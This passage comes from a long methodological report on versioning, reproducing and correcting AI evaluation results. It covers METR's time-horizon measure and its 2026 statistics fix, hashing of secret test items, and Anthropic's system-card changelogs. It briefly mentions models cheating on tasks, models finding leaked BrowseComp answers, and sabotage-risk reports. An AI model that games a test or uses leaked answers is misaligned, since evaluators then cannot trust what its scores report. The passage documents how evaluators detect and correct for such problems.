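A task version also means little outside the program that uses it. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, another popular tool, gives its tasks version numbers too, but other programs run tests with the same names. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 or 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU, depending on the program. They also compared two calculations of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For Llama-2-7B, one script gave 5.47 and the harness gave 8.79. The total prediction error was identical, but the script divided it by the number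 of tokens, or word fragments, and the harness divided it by the number of words.

HELM's release numbers let people cite a specific set of published results, but they don't guarantee that anyone can recreate the test. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran a product-matching test from HELM's recipe, they got none of the original items. They traced the problem to data-processing software that had changed the order of the rows, and therefore which items were selected.

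MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, uses a single version number to cover many parts of its safety benchmark. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which followed version 0.5. Version 1.0 includes a written standard for 12 kinds of hazard, practice prompts, hidden prompts, a group of specially trained judge models and a five-step grading scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". The version number is convenient to cite because two grades from version 1.0 should share all of these. But when the number changes, a reader can't tell from it alone whether the prompts, the judges or the grading scale changed. Outsiders also can't check that the hidden prompts stayed the same within a version.

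### A numbering rule and some test cases

Existing advice on version numbers conflicts over bug fixes. The Network suggests semantic versioning, the usual scheme for software, in which the first number of a version such as 1.0.0 is for significant design changes, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Inspect Evals raises its main number for any bug fix that affects results. If a company repairs a grader that mistook refusals for compliance, it would therefore raise the third number under the Network's scheme but the main number under Inspect Evals'. The Inspect Evals rule is better for people who compare scores, because a reader who sees 1.0.0 become 1.0.1 will assume that nothing important changed.

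However, a single number doesn't separate changes that testers can adjust for from changes that produce a different test. A three-part number can do this if each part depends on what readers may do with an old and a new score:

- The third number goes up when the scores remain comparable. The model gets the same inputs under the same conditions, and stored transcripts get the same verdicts.
- The second number goes up when the test still measures the same thing but scores may shift. Readers should compare the two scores only after a linking study, in which both versions score the same models or answers.
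- The first number goes up when the test measures something else, or when a linking study fails.

Applied to some real changes, the rule gives these results.

| Change | Number that goes up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench downloads its data only when needed | Third | The tasks are the same |
| MLE-Bench allows more time per item | Second | The tasks are the same, but scores may rise |
| A better program screens BrowseComp for leaked answers | Second | The definition of a valid answer is the same, but some verdicts change |
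| Gemma 4 replaces Gemma 3 as judge | Second, then first | The ranking of items changes, so the linking study fails |
| Anthropic adds a category of requests about illegal substances | First | The overall rate covers a different mix of harms |
| HELM runs HarmBench without attacks | First | The score no longer measures resistance to attack |

In the fifth case, a company that adds a category can still continue the old series by publishing a separate rate for the old categories.

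A change of answer format can also create a new measure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later had the same models pick out every correct answer, which is much harder, and o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. No formula can convert 59% into both 35% and 44%, so this change requires a new first number. The question sets also differed slightly, but the single-answer format may have been too easy to separate the two models.

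The rule is harder to apply when the judge's verdicts vary between identical runs, as GPT-5.4 mini's do. Such a judge would fail a same-verdict check even if nobody had changed anything, so testers would need to compare the new version with a repeat run of the old one. They should also compare it with the first release in the series from time to time, because small changes can add up to a large one.

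The people who choose the version number may want to call a change minor. If they publish the count of changed verdicts with each new version, readers can check whether the change was minor. Readers also can't tell from a version number whether the old score was wrong. The BrowseComp change, for example, needed a correction as well as a new version number.

### Keeping test items secret

Companies often have good reason to keep test items private, because some would help an attacker and later models may train on any that become public. A company can still commit to a fixed set of items by publishing a cryptographic hash of them.

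A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. The company publishes the string with its safety figure and keeps the file. If someone disputes the figure, an auditor gets the file, computes the hash again and compares it with the published string.

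Short or predictable files need extra protection. The answer key to ten questions with four options each has 4¹⁰ possible versions, or about a million, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in seconds to find the one that matches. To prevent this kind of guessing, the company can add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, and store that string with the file. If it also hashes each item separately, with a different random string for each, it can reveal one disputed question for anyone to check without exposing the rest.

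Sunkavalli used a simple version of this method for the English essays, which the original competition's rules don't allow others to redistribute. The study released its scores with the official essay numbers and a script that uses a checksum to test whether a reader has the right source file.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed. The company may have sent the model other items, or left some out, and the items themselves may be bad. Hashing the transcripts at the same time helps, since an auditor can check that they contain the right items, but a dishonest company could fabricate them. It could also publish hashes of five different test sets and later reveal whichever one suits it, unless it ties each hash to a particular claim from the start. The hash is useless if the company loses the file, and a harmless edit, such as a changed line ending, breaks the match just as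 a changed question would.

The alternative is to deposit the items with a third party. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, suggests something similar. It says that a developer that withholds sensitive details from its public report should give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers then know that someone else has seen the details, but the body must also keep a copy or a hash of the items to prove later that they did not change.

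A third party that runs the test can also confirm which items the model received. The US standards agency NIST started such a programme in 2026, initially for models that handle both images and text. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme uses test data that the models have not encountered.

Depositing the test items with a custodian means trusting the custodian instead of the company. The custodian could leak the items, lose them or come under pressure from a developer or a government. Deposit also costs money for as long as the figure matters. It works well alongside a public hash, which lets outsiders check that neither the company nor the custodian has changed the file, provided that someone they trust can inspect it.

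### What reporting standards require and what reports contain

Published evaluations contain little of this information, and the standards that call for it are recent, voluntary and mostly narrow. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a report should give the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the number of items and runs. If a model did the grading, the report should name it, describe any modifications and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or other graders. All this must be in the report itself. None of the criteria covers the analysis code or the date of the test.

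Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. None of the three fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or said concretely what results would have changed the conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, so other companies were probably doing worse. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving.

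The Network's guidance goes further on logs and software versions, but it excludes refusal tests, agents and attacks on safeguards. The invented refusal test would therefore fall outside the scope of both documents, although most of their advice applies equally to it. The Network builds on US guidance that was still a draft in early 2026, when NIST invited comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

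Batzner and colleagues chose to require few fields, whereas STREAM requires many. Their shared database requires an identifier, the source, the model, the results and the retrieval date, but the test date is optional. As a result, it could accept more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, including many that a strict standard would have rejected. Nobody can alter a record after it is accepted, so contributors handle errors through separate corrections and retractions.

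This approach also shows which details are missing from the records. Every record in the 31 formats included the model's name, but on average across the formats, only 27% included the platform that ran it and 23% included the temperature.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from EvalCards, analysed about 102,000 results, largely from the same database. It grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each for the minimum details needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, these were the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, they also included the scaffold software, the plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations.

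For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and a third party had reported results. On average, the third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. The 0.0% may understate what developers disclosed, because these rates count only settings that reached the database. If a developer mentions the temperature in the text of a system card and a contributor copies only the table of scores, the temperature counts as missing.

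Disagreements between scores are hard to resolve when the evaluation settings are missing. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 51.9% of those cases the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those gaps will be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sample size. But without the settings, a reader can't tell which gaps are due to chance and which are due to differences in the evaluation setup.

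Reuel and colleagues also provide a field for whether a model or benchmark is still active, deprecated or superseded, but nobody had filled it in for any of the 635 benchmarks. The EvalEval coalition runs the project's website, where it now asks developers to disclose the version of the scaffold software, the test set and the number of attempts, and offers a way to report wrong scores. OpenEval, another shared database, gives every test item its own identifier, so someone who finds a faulty question could more easily trace the scores that included it.

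The link from a score to a decision gets less attention. STREAM requires a report to connect its overall conclusions to the evaluation results. Batzner and colleagues' shared database records the source, model, settings, results and individual answers, but not the conclusions that rely on them. Someone who corrects a score there has to find out separately which safety claims it supported.

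## Linking old and new scores: METR's time horizons

Readers can tell from a new version number that two scores may not be comparable, but not how large the gap between the versions is. To measure the gap, a tester has to score the same model with both versions of the evaluation.

### Re-grading, re-running and anchor sets

If only the grader has changed, the tester can re-grade the stored transcripts, as Failure-First did, and any difference in score comes from the grading. Re-grading works even after a vendor has withdrawn the model. It can't measure the effect of a new scaffold or a reworded request, because the transcripts contain only what the model did with the old scaffold and wording.

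For those changes, the tester has to run the new version of the test on the old snapshot, which is possible only while that snapshot is available. The difference between the old and new scores combines the effects of every change to the test with the ordinary variation between runs.

Testers can combine the two methods to separate the changes. Suppose the company in the invented example replaces both its grader and the template it uses to present each request, and has enough requests that chance doesn't matter. It runs the same snapshot with both templates and scores both sets of transcripts with both graders.

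| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old template | 4% | 5% |
| New template | 5% | 7% |

The rate has risen by three points. If the company first re-grades the old transcripts with the new grader, it will attribute one point to the grader and two to the template. If it first scores the new transcripts with the old grader, it will attribute one point to the template and two to the grader. Both breakdowns are correct. The changes interact, perhaps because the new template produces longer answers and the new grader is harsher on those. The company needs results for all four combinations of template and grader to see that the split depends on the order.

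An anchor set is a fixed set of responses that both the old and the new instrument score. The tester can choose responses that range from clear refusals to clear compliance, and reuse the same set for years to check each new grader. Scoring the anchor set takes much less work than re-grading everything.

However, the tester has to assume that the shift on the anchors also holds elsewhere. It didn't in Zhang and Yang's Gemma upgrade, where the shift was much larger on the anchors than on the other proposals. Anchor responses also can't show the effect of new items or a new scaffold. To link scores across that kind of change, the tester needs to run several models on both versions of the test.

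### A paired example

Suppose the company re-grades 1,000 transcripts. The old grader flagged 50 of them as harmful and the new one flags 78, with 38 flagged by both.

| | New grader flags | New grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader flags | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Old grader passes | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The harmful rate rises from 5% to 7.8%, a shift of 2.8 points. The 948 transcripts on which the graders agree contribute nothing to the shift. It comes entirely from the 40 that only the new grader flags minus the 12 that only the old one flagged. With b = 12, c = 40 and n = 1,000, the shift d and its standard error (SE) are:

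d = (c − b) / n = 0.028

SE = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n = √(52 − 0.784) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0072

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, or about 1.4 to 4.2 points.

If the graders had instead scored two separate samples of 1,000 transcripts and produced the same two rates, the standard error would be:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) ≈ 0.0109

With a separate sample for each grader, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 4.9 points, 50% wider than with pairing, because one sample might happen to contain more harmful answers than the other. Pairing removes this source of error because both graders get the same transcripts. To match the precision of pairing with separate samples, the company would need about 2,300 transcripts for each grader.

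With a smaller shift, pairing can change the conclusion. If the new grader flagged 65 transcripts, including 47 of the original 50, the paired interval would be 0.6 to 2.4 points. The interval from separate samples would be −0.5 to 3.5, which is compatible with no change.

On these 1,000 transcripts, the shift is exactly 2.8 points. The interval applies to other transcripts of the same kind and assumes the transcripts are independent. If the company had sent 100 requests ten times each, the true uncertainty would probably be larger. If the grader is a judge whose verdicts vary between identical runs, the company also needs to run the old judge again for comparison.

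None of this shows which grader is right. Someone can settle that by reading the 52 disputed transcripts in a day or so, which is much faster than checking all 1,000. They should also read a sample of the other 948, because both graders may have made the same mistake.

### How METR defines a time horizon

METR, which assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, has faced all of these problems with its best-known measure, the time horizon. It expresses a model's ability as the length of task the model can complete, and people use it to track how fast AI is becoming able to work without supervision. METR has changed the tasks, software and statistics behind the measure, and has published figures from before and after these changes.

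METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the results appear, defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs, so a model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the task and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For the rest, it uses estimates.

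A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Programs and people then look for runs in which the model cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to re-score them. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In the version that METR set out in a note of 20 March 2026, the probability p that a model succeeds at a task of length t is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

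The fit gives two numbers for each model, h and β. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope is β, which governs how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, a model should succeed at 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes.

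The curve is a simplification because models of the same overall ability are good at different things. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the uncertainty by drawing groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts at random from its own data, refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. They mostly reflect the small number of tasks, so they indicate how different the horizon might have been with another set of tasks.

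### What changed in version 1.1

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long a human takes to complete them, and 13 got both. That left 102 tasks the same in both versions. METR also moved from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

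METR needed longer tasks because fewer and fewer of its existing ones were too hard for the best models. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate in version 1.0 to 2.3 times in version 1.1. But METR had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the times for the others.

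The tasks that METR removed or altered mostly had confusing instructions, an easy way to cheat or a faulty scoring program. Version 1.1 therefore mixed corrections with new material. For the task changes, the release compares only the complete old suite with the complete new one, so a reader can't tell how much of any change in scores came from repairing faults.

These are some of the models with estimates in both versions, in minutes:

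| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. GPT-4 1106 is an exception, with a new estimate below its old interval's lower bound of 4.0 minutes. This check is lenient because the old intervals allow for a completely different set of tasks, while the two suites share many tasks. Using the intervals here is like treating the paired graders as if they had scored separate samples. METR makes the same point about its trend estimates.

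The trend became steeper because the older models moved down and the newer ones moved up. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the best horizon fell from 165 days to 131. That is a fall of about 20%, which METR describes as progress being 20% more rapid. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time, so it actually rose by about 26% (165/131 ≈ 1.26). Over a year, the old rate multiplies the horizon by 4.6 and the new one by 6.9.

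METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It accepts that this slightly changes what it is estimating and considers the better suite worth that change. This is a borderline case under the numbering rule proposed earlier. "1.1" is defensible because the definition of a horizon stayed the same and METR published a comparison of old and new scores.

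### Separating the software from the tasks

METR's runs let readers separate the effect of the new tasks on scores from the effect of the new software. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria, the old software, and Inspect, the new software. It also ran three of those models on the new tasks in both programs. For those three, the horizons in minutes form the same kind of four-way comparison as in the invented example of the grader and template.

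| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching the software to Inspect made very little difference on the new tasks, and METR concludes that it explains only a small share of the changes in scores. The switch shortened o3's time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks but lengthened it by three minutes on the new ones. The new tasks therefore account for 41 minutes of o3's gain if the software is changed first and 22 minutes if the tasks are changed first, though much of that difference may be noise.

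The confidence intervals on these horizons can't show whether the choice of program affects the scores, because they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both programs ran the same tasks. METR therefore used a paired t-test, which follows the same principle as the grader example. For each model, it calculated the difference in success rate between Vivaria and Inspect on every task and tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect.

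Vivaria and Inspect use different scaffolds and prompts, and METR suspects that the older scaffold happened to suit those two models slightly better. METR also compared the programs task by task. Only three tasks showed a significant difference, which is no more than chance could produce across so many comparisons, and METR found no common cause for the outliers. If the move had broken a group of tasks, this comparison would probably have shown it.

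### Retired models and long trends

Version 1.0 covered 33 models and version 1.1 only 14. METR skipped some models because they were far from the frontier at release, so new estimates would hardly have affected the trend. Others were no longer publicly available. A third group, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the scaffold because they predate the way models now call tools. Anyone can still download GPT-2, so keeping a model available doesn't guarantee that evaluators can run a modern test on it.

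To draw a trend from 2019 onwards, METR joined the old estimates for those three early models to the new estimates for later ones. The joined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as in version 1.0. The match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both trend lines share their earliest points, and the points at either end of a line affect its slope most.

A trend that joins old and new scores can also contain a false bend. Suppose a new suite raised every model's horizon by 30%, and the tester couldn't re-run the oldest models. The line would jump at the join by about 50 days of progress at the 131-day doubling time, even though no model had improved.

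If the shift were 30% for every model, the tester could measure it on the models tested on both versions and adjust the old figures. In METR's results, the shift differed so much between models that this adjustment could be badly wrong. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. Applying the same factor to GPT-4 1106 would have raised its horizon from 8.5 minutes to 13, but its measured horizon on the new version was 3.6 minutes.

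The difference between versions also depends on which surviving models are compared. From GPT-4 0314 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times in version 1.0 and 6.5 times in version 1.1, which is 13% more growth. If the comparison starts from GPT-4 1106 instead, version 1.1 shows 27% more growth. METR's published trends use more models, but not the same set in each version, which may explain some of the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days.

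A tester who knows that a model will soon be withdrawn can run it early on the new version of the test. METR did this for o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4, running both on the new tasks while it was still using the old software. This kept both models on the trend, but the trend then mixed results from the old and new software. Developers have an advantage over outside testers because they can keep the weights of their own models after withdrawing them from customers.

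The tester could also fit the trend using only the tasks that did not change. This needs no re-runs if the tester has kept the old results. But the unchanged tasks include few of the long ones needed to measure the newest models, so the trend would become unreliable at the recent end, which is the part most readers look at.

### The error of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the statistics. No model had to take the test again. To fit the curve, METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It measures this with the log-likelihood, L, which is higher when the curve gave a high probability to what actually happened. The method described in its March note maximises L alone, but the program had been maximising something else:

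10 × L − β²

The second term is a penalty that grows with the slope. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to stop a model from fitting noise. METR had no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, but the penalty did so and made every curve a little too flat.

A flatter curve inflates the horizons of strong models because most of their data come from tasks shorter than the horizon. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough that it usually fails. The 50% point then has to be extrapolated. The curve falls to 50% at eight hours if its slope is 1 and at 9.3 hours if its slope is 0.9, so the horizon grows by 17% with no change in the model's performance.

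The effect is reversed for a weak model. If it succeeds at only 20% of two-hour tasks, the curve has to extend back towards shorter tasks to reach 50%. The curve reaches 50% at 30 minutes with a slope of 1 and at about 26 minutes with a slope of 0.9. The penalty therefore made the strongest models look better and tended to make the weakest look worse, which exaggerated the progress between them.

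METR effectively removed the penalty by raising the multiplier on L from 10 to 100,000, which left the penalty in the code but made it too small to matter. This change cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less.

METR announced the change on its results page, in one line of a dated list of updates: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The line leaves out which models changed, in which direction and by how much. On 20 March, METR published a note that explained the mistake, gave the 20% figure and charted every model before and after. The note is a good correction, but it came 17 days later and in a different place. METR also publishes its code and data, so a determined reader could have worked out the effect sooner.

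The January release came before the correction, so the horizons in its tables and its 131-day doubling time include the penalty. Without the penalty, horizons are lower for recent models and slightly higher for the weakest ones, so the true doubling time should be somewhat longer.

Old figures can also remain on a page after its results are updated. In early September 2026, the Q&A on METR's results page still gave GPT-5 a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, close to its version 1.0 estimate of 2 hours and 18 minutes. The January estimate under version 1.1 was more than an hour longer. The Q&A used the shorter figure only as an illustration, but didn't label it with a version.

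### Choices that are not errors

After one mistake in the statistics, METR went looking for others. Its March note tries out a range of reasonable alternatives, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and so depended most on the shape of the curve. These are some of the results for its 50% horizon:

| Analysis | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 12 hours |
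| Same slope for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Some of the variation comes from very short tasks. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on them, but models occasionally fail, and even a few such failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The horizon fell because the new curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

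The private-task result depends on an even smaller part of the suite. Most of METR's tasks are secret, but the five RE-Bench tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on these tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and the model also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR therefore suspects the drop on private tasks shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

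The noise adjustment corrects for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its professionals fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to be among them if someone overestimated its length. To estimate the effect on the horizons, METR added more noise, measured how they changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The simulation suggests that frontier models' horizons should be about 30% shorter, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

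These alternatives are matters of judgement, so METR has no correct value to restore, as it did with the penalty, which was a mistaken departure from the intended method. METR can choose whether to use private tasks alone, and a horizon from either set of tasks is accurate if it is labelled with the set used. METR should publish the range of horizons these choices produce. If it later adopts one of the alternatives, the new figures should supersede the old ones.

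The distinction isn't always obvious from the mathematics. Fitting the same slope for all models is the extreme case of a penalty that pulls slopes towards their average instead of towards zero. This fit predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other method METR tried, including the current one, so a method closely related to the mistake may be an improvement.

Opus 4.6's published interval already contained nearly all of these results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published two days after the correction, gave the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

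METR's curve treats each tenfold increase in human time as an equal step in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside re-analysis of 26 models on the 228 tasks, dropped that assumption. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The GPT-4 models started near the bottom of the two-to-30-minute range, so some of the rapid growth in horizons after them may reflect the scale itself.

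*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focuses on the human times, including the failed attempts that METR leaves out of its averages. Counting those failures raised horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's noise adjustment lowers them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

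If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time can change if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have caused such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger professionals, and has asked METR for the data to check. The changes in version 1.1 did not affect all models equally, and they moved the doubling time by much more than 10%.

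### Beyond the range of the old suite

By May 2026, version 1.1 could no longer measure some models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also put a notice on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The notice described the upper limit of the test and didn't withdraw any figure or suggest that someone had made a mistake.

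METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

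A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 131 in January. The drop may reflect a further acceleration, but the January update alone shortened the doubling time by 34 days without any new models. Comparing the two figures is sound only if the comparison uses the same statistical method and models that ran on both suites. The January figure also predates the removal of the penalty.

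Some of the new tasks also need human graders. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. A program can score a coding task the same way every year, but human reviewers may leave or change their minds. To compare next year's designs with this year's, METR will need to keep some of this year's as an anchor set for next year's reviewers to score.

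Cotra suggested in March that the idea of a time horizon might also break down at several weeks of work, because large projects can usually be divided into smaller pieces for different people to do. METR already counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Most month-long software projects fall somewhere between that and a single indivisible task. A model that can reliably do a week's work might complete many of these projects by dividing them up, and its measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

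## Corrections in the labs' system cards

METR announced its statistical mistake in one line on a results page, whereas Anthropic usually corrects a system card by publishing a new version with a dated changelog at the front. Some changelog entries record only changes in capitalization, while others record replaced scores or a rewritten description of a safeguard.

### What Anthropic's changelogs contain

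Most entries are minor. In the weeks after it published the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic standardised the capitals in its footnotes and changed the score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. A better program for detecting cheating found three more invalid answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Anthropic also replaced "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified" throughout. This correction was more important because OSWorld-Verified is a repaired version of the original computer-use test, and scores on the two aren't interchangeable.

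Anthropic changed how the Opus 4.6 card described an earlier safety commitment. In the Opus 4.5 card, it had promised to write reports on the risk that later models would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. The Opus 4.6 card first described this promise as covering "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". On 10 February 2026, Anthropic changed "models" to "frontier models" and explained that the original promise had used that term. A week later it released Sonnet 4.6, which it doesn't consider a frontier model, with a short analysis of sabotage risk instead of a full report. Under the broader wording, readers could have argued that Sonnet 4.6 needed a full report, though it scored slightly below Opus 4.5 on two coding tests. The changelog quotes both wordings, so readers can check them against the Opus 4.5 card.

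A mistake about training data can undermine a score that the tester calculated correctly. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic originally stated that the only questions it had used in training from ARC-AGI-1, a visual puzzle test, were the public training questions. In fact, the training data also drew on the public test questions, and the card's chart showed scores on those same questions. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores from a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

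Labs also need to correct errors in the test settings they report. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". The changelog lists no change to the score, but an outsider who repeated the test with the 1M limit might have got a lower one.

Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against helping others to develop frontier AI. In June 2026, two days after publishing the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) changed the safeguard to pass such requests to an Opus model and updated the card's descriptions to match. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard. The old description was accurate when Anthropic wrote it. Apart from some passages on model welfare that Anthropic deliberately kept, the card no longer describes the original safeguard, so readers who want to know how it worked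 need an old copy.

### How Anthropic rescored BrowseComp

Anthropic made four BrowseComp corrections on 6 March 2026. One was the correction that lowered Opus 4.6's score by three answers. Another lowered the score for Opus 4.6 directing a team of agents, and the other two were the same corrections for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each answer is worth about 0.08 points, and readers can convert the scores back into numbers of answers.

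| Model and setup | Old score | New score | Answers lost, according to the notice | Answers lost, calculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 3 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 6 | 7 |

In the single-agent setup, Anthropic marked each newly flagged answer as wrong without re-running the question. In the multi-agent setup, the program flagged 11 answers from each model. Anthropic blocked the pages with leaked solutions and re-ran those questions. Opus 4.6 then got eight of its 11 right, and Sonnet 4.6 got five.

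The single-agent scores therefore probably slightly understate what the models can do without leaked answers, since a model that found a leaked answer might have found the answer legitimately with more searching. If Sonnet 4.6 alone had recovered the same share of its flagged answers as it did in a team, it would have regained about four of the nine and scored 74.3%.

A tester could reasonably count any leaked answer as a failure, but should then do so for both setups. Without the re-runs, Opus 4.6's multi-agent score would have been 85.94%, and the benefit of using a team would have been 2.21 points instead of 2.84.

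Anthropic re-checked only the best-scoring single-agent setting. The cards also report how BrowseComp scores rise as a model gets more computation, but the scores for the lower settings still come from the old screening program, so the comparison mixes two screening methods. If the lower settings' results also contain leaked answers, the benefit of the highest setting is slightly larger than it appears.

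The notice also leaves one of Sonnet 4.6's answers unexplained. Losing six answers would lower the multi-agent score by 0.47 points, but it fell by 0.55, which is exactly seven answers. Perhaps another answer changed during the re-run, or someone miscounted the remaining answers. The discrepancy is not a sign of misconduct, particularly as the published score is lower than it would be with six lost answers.

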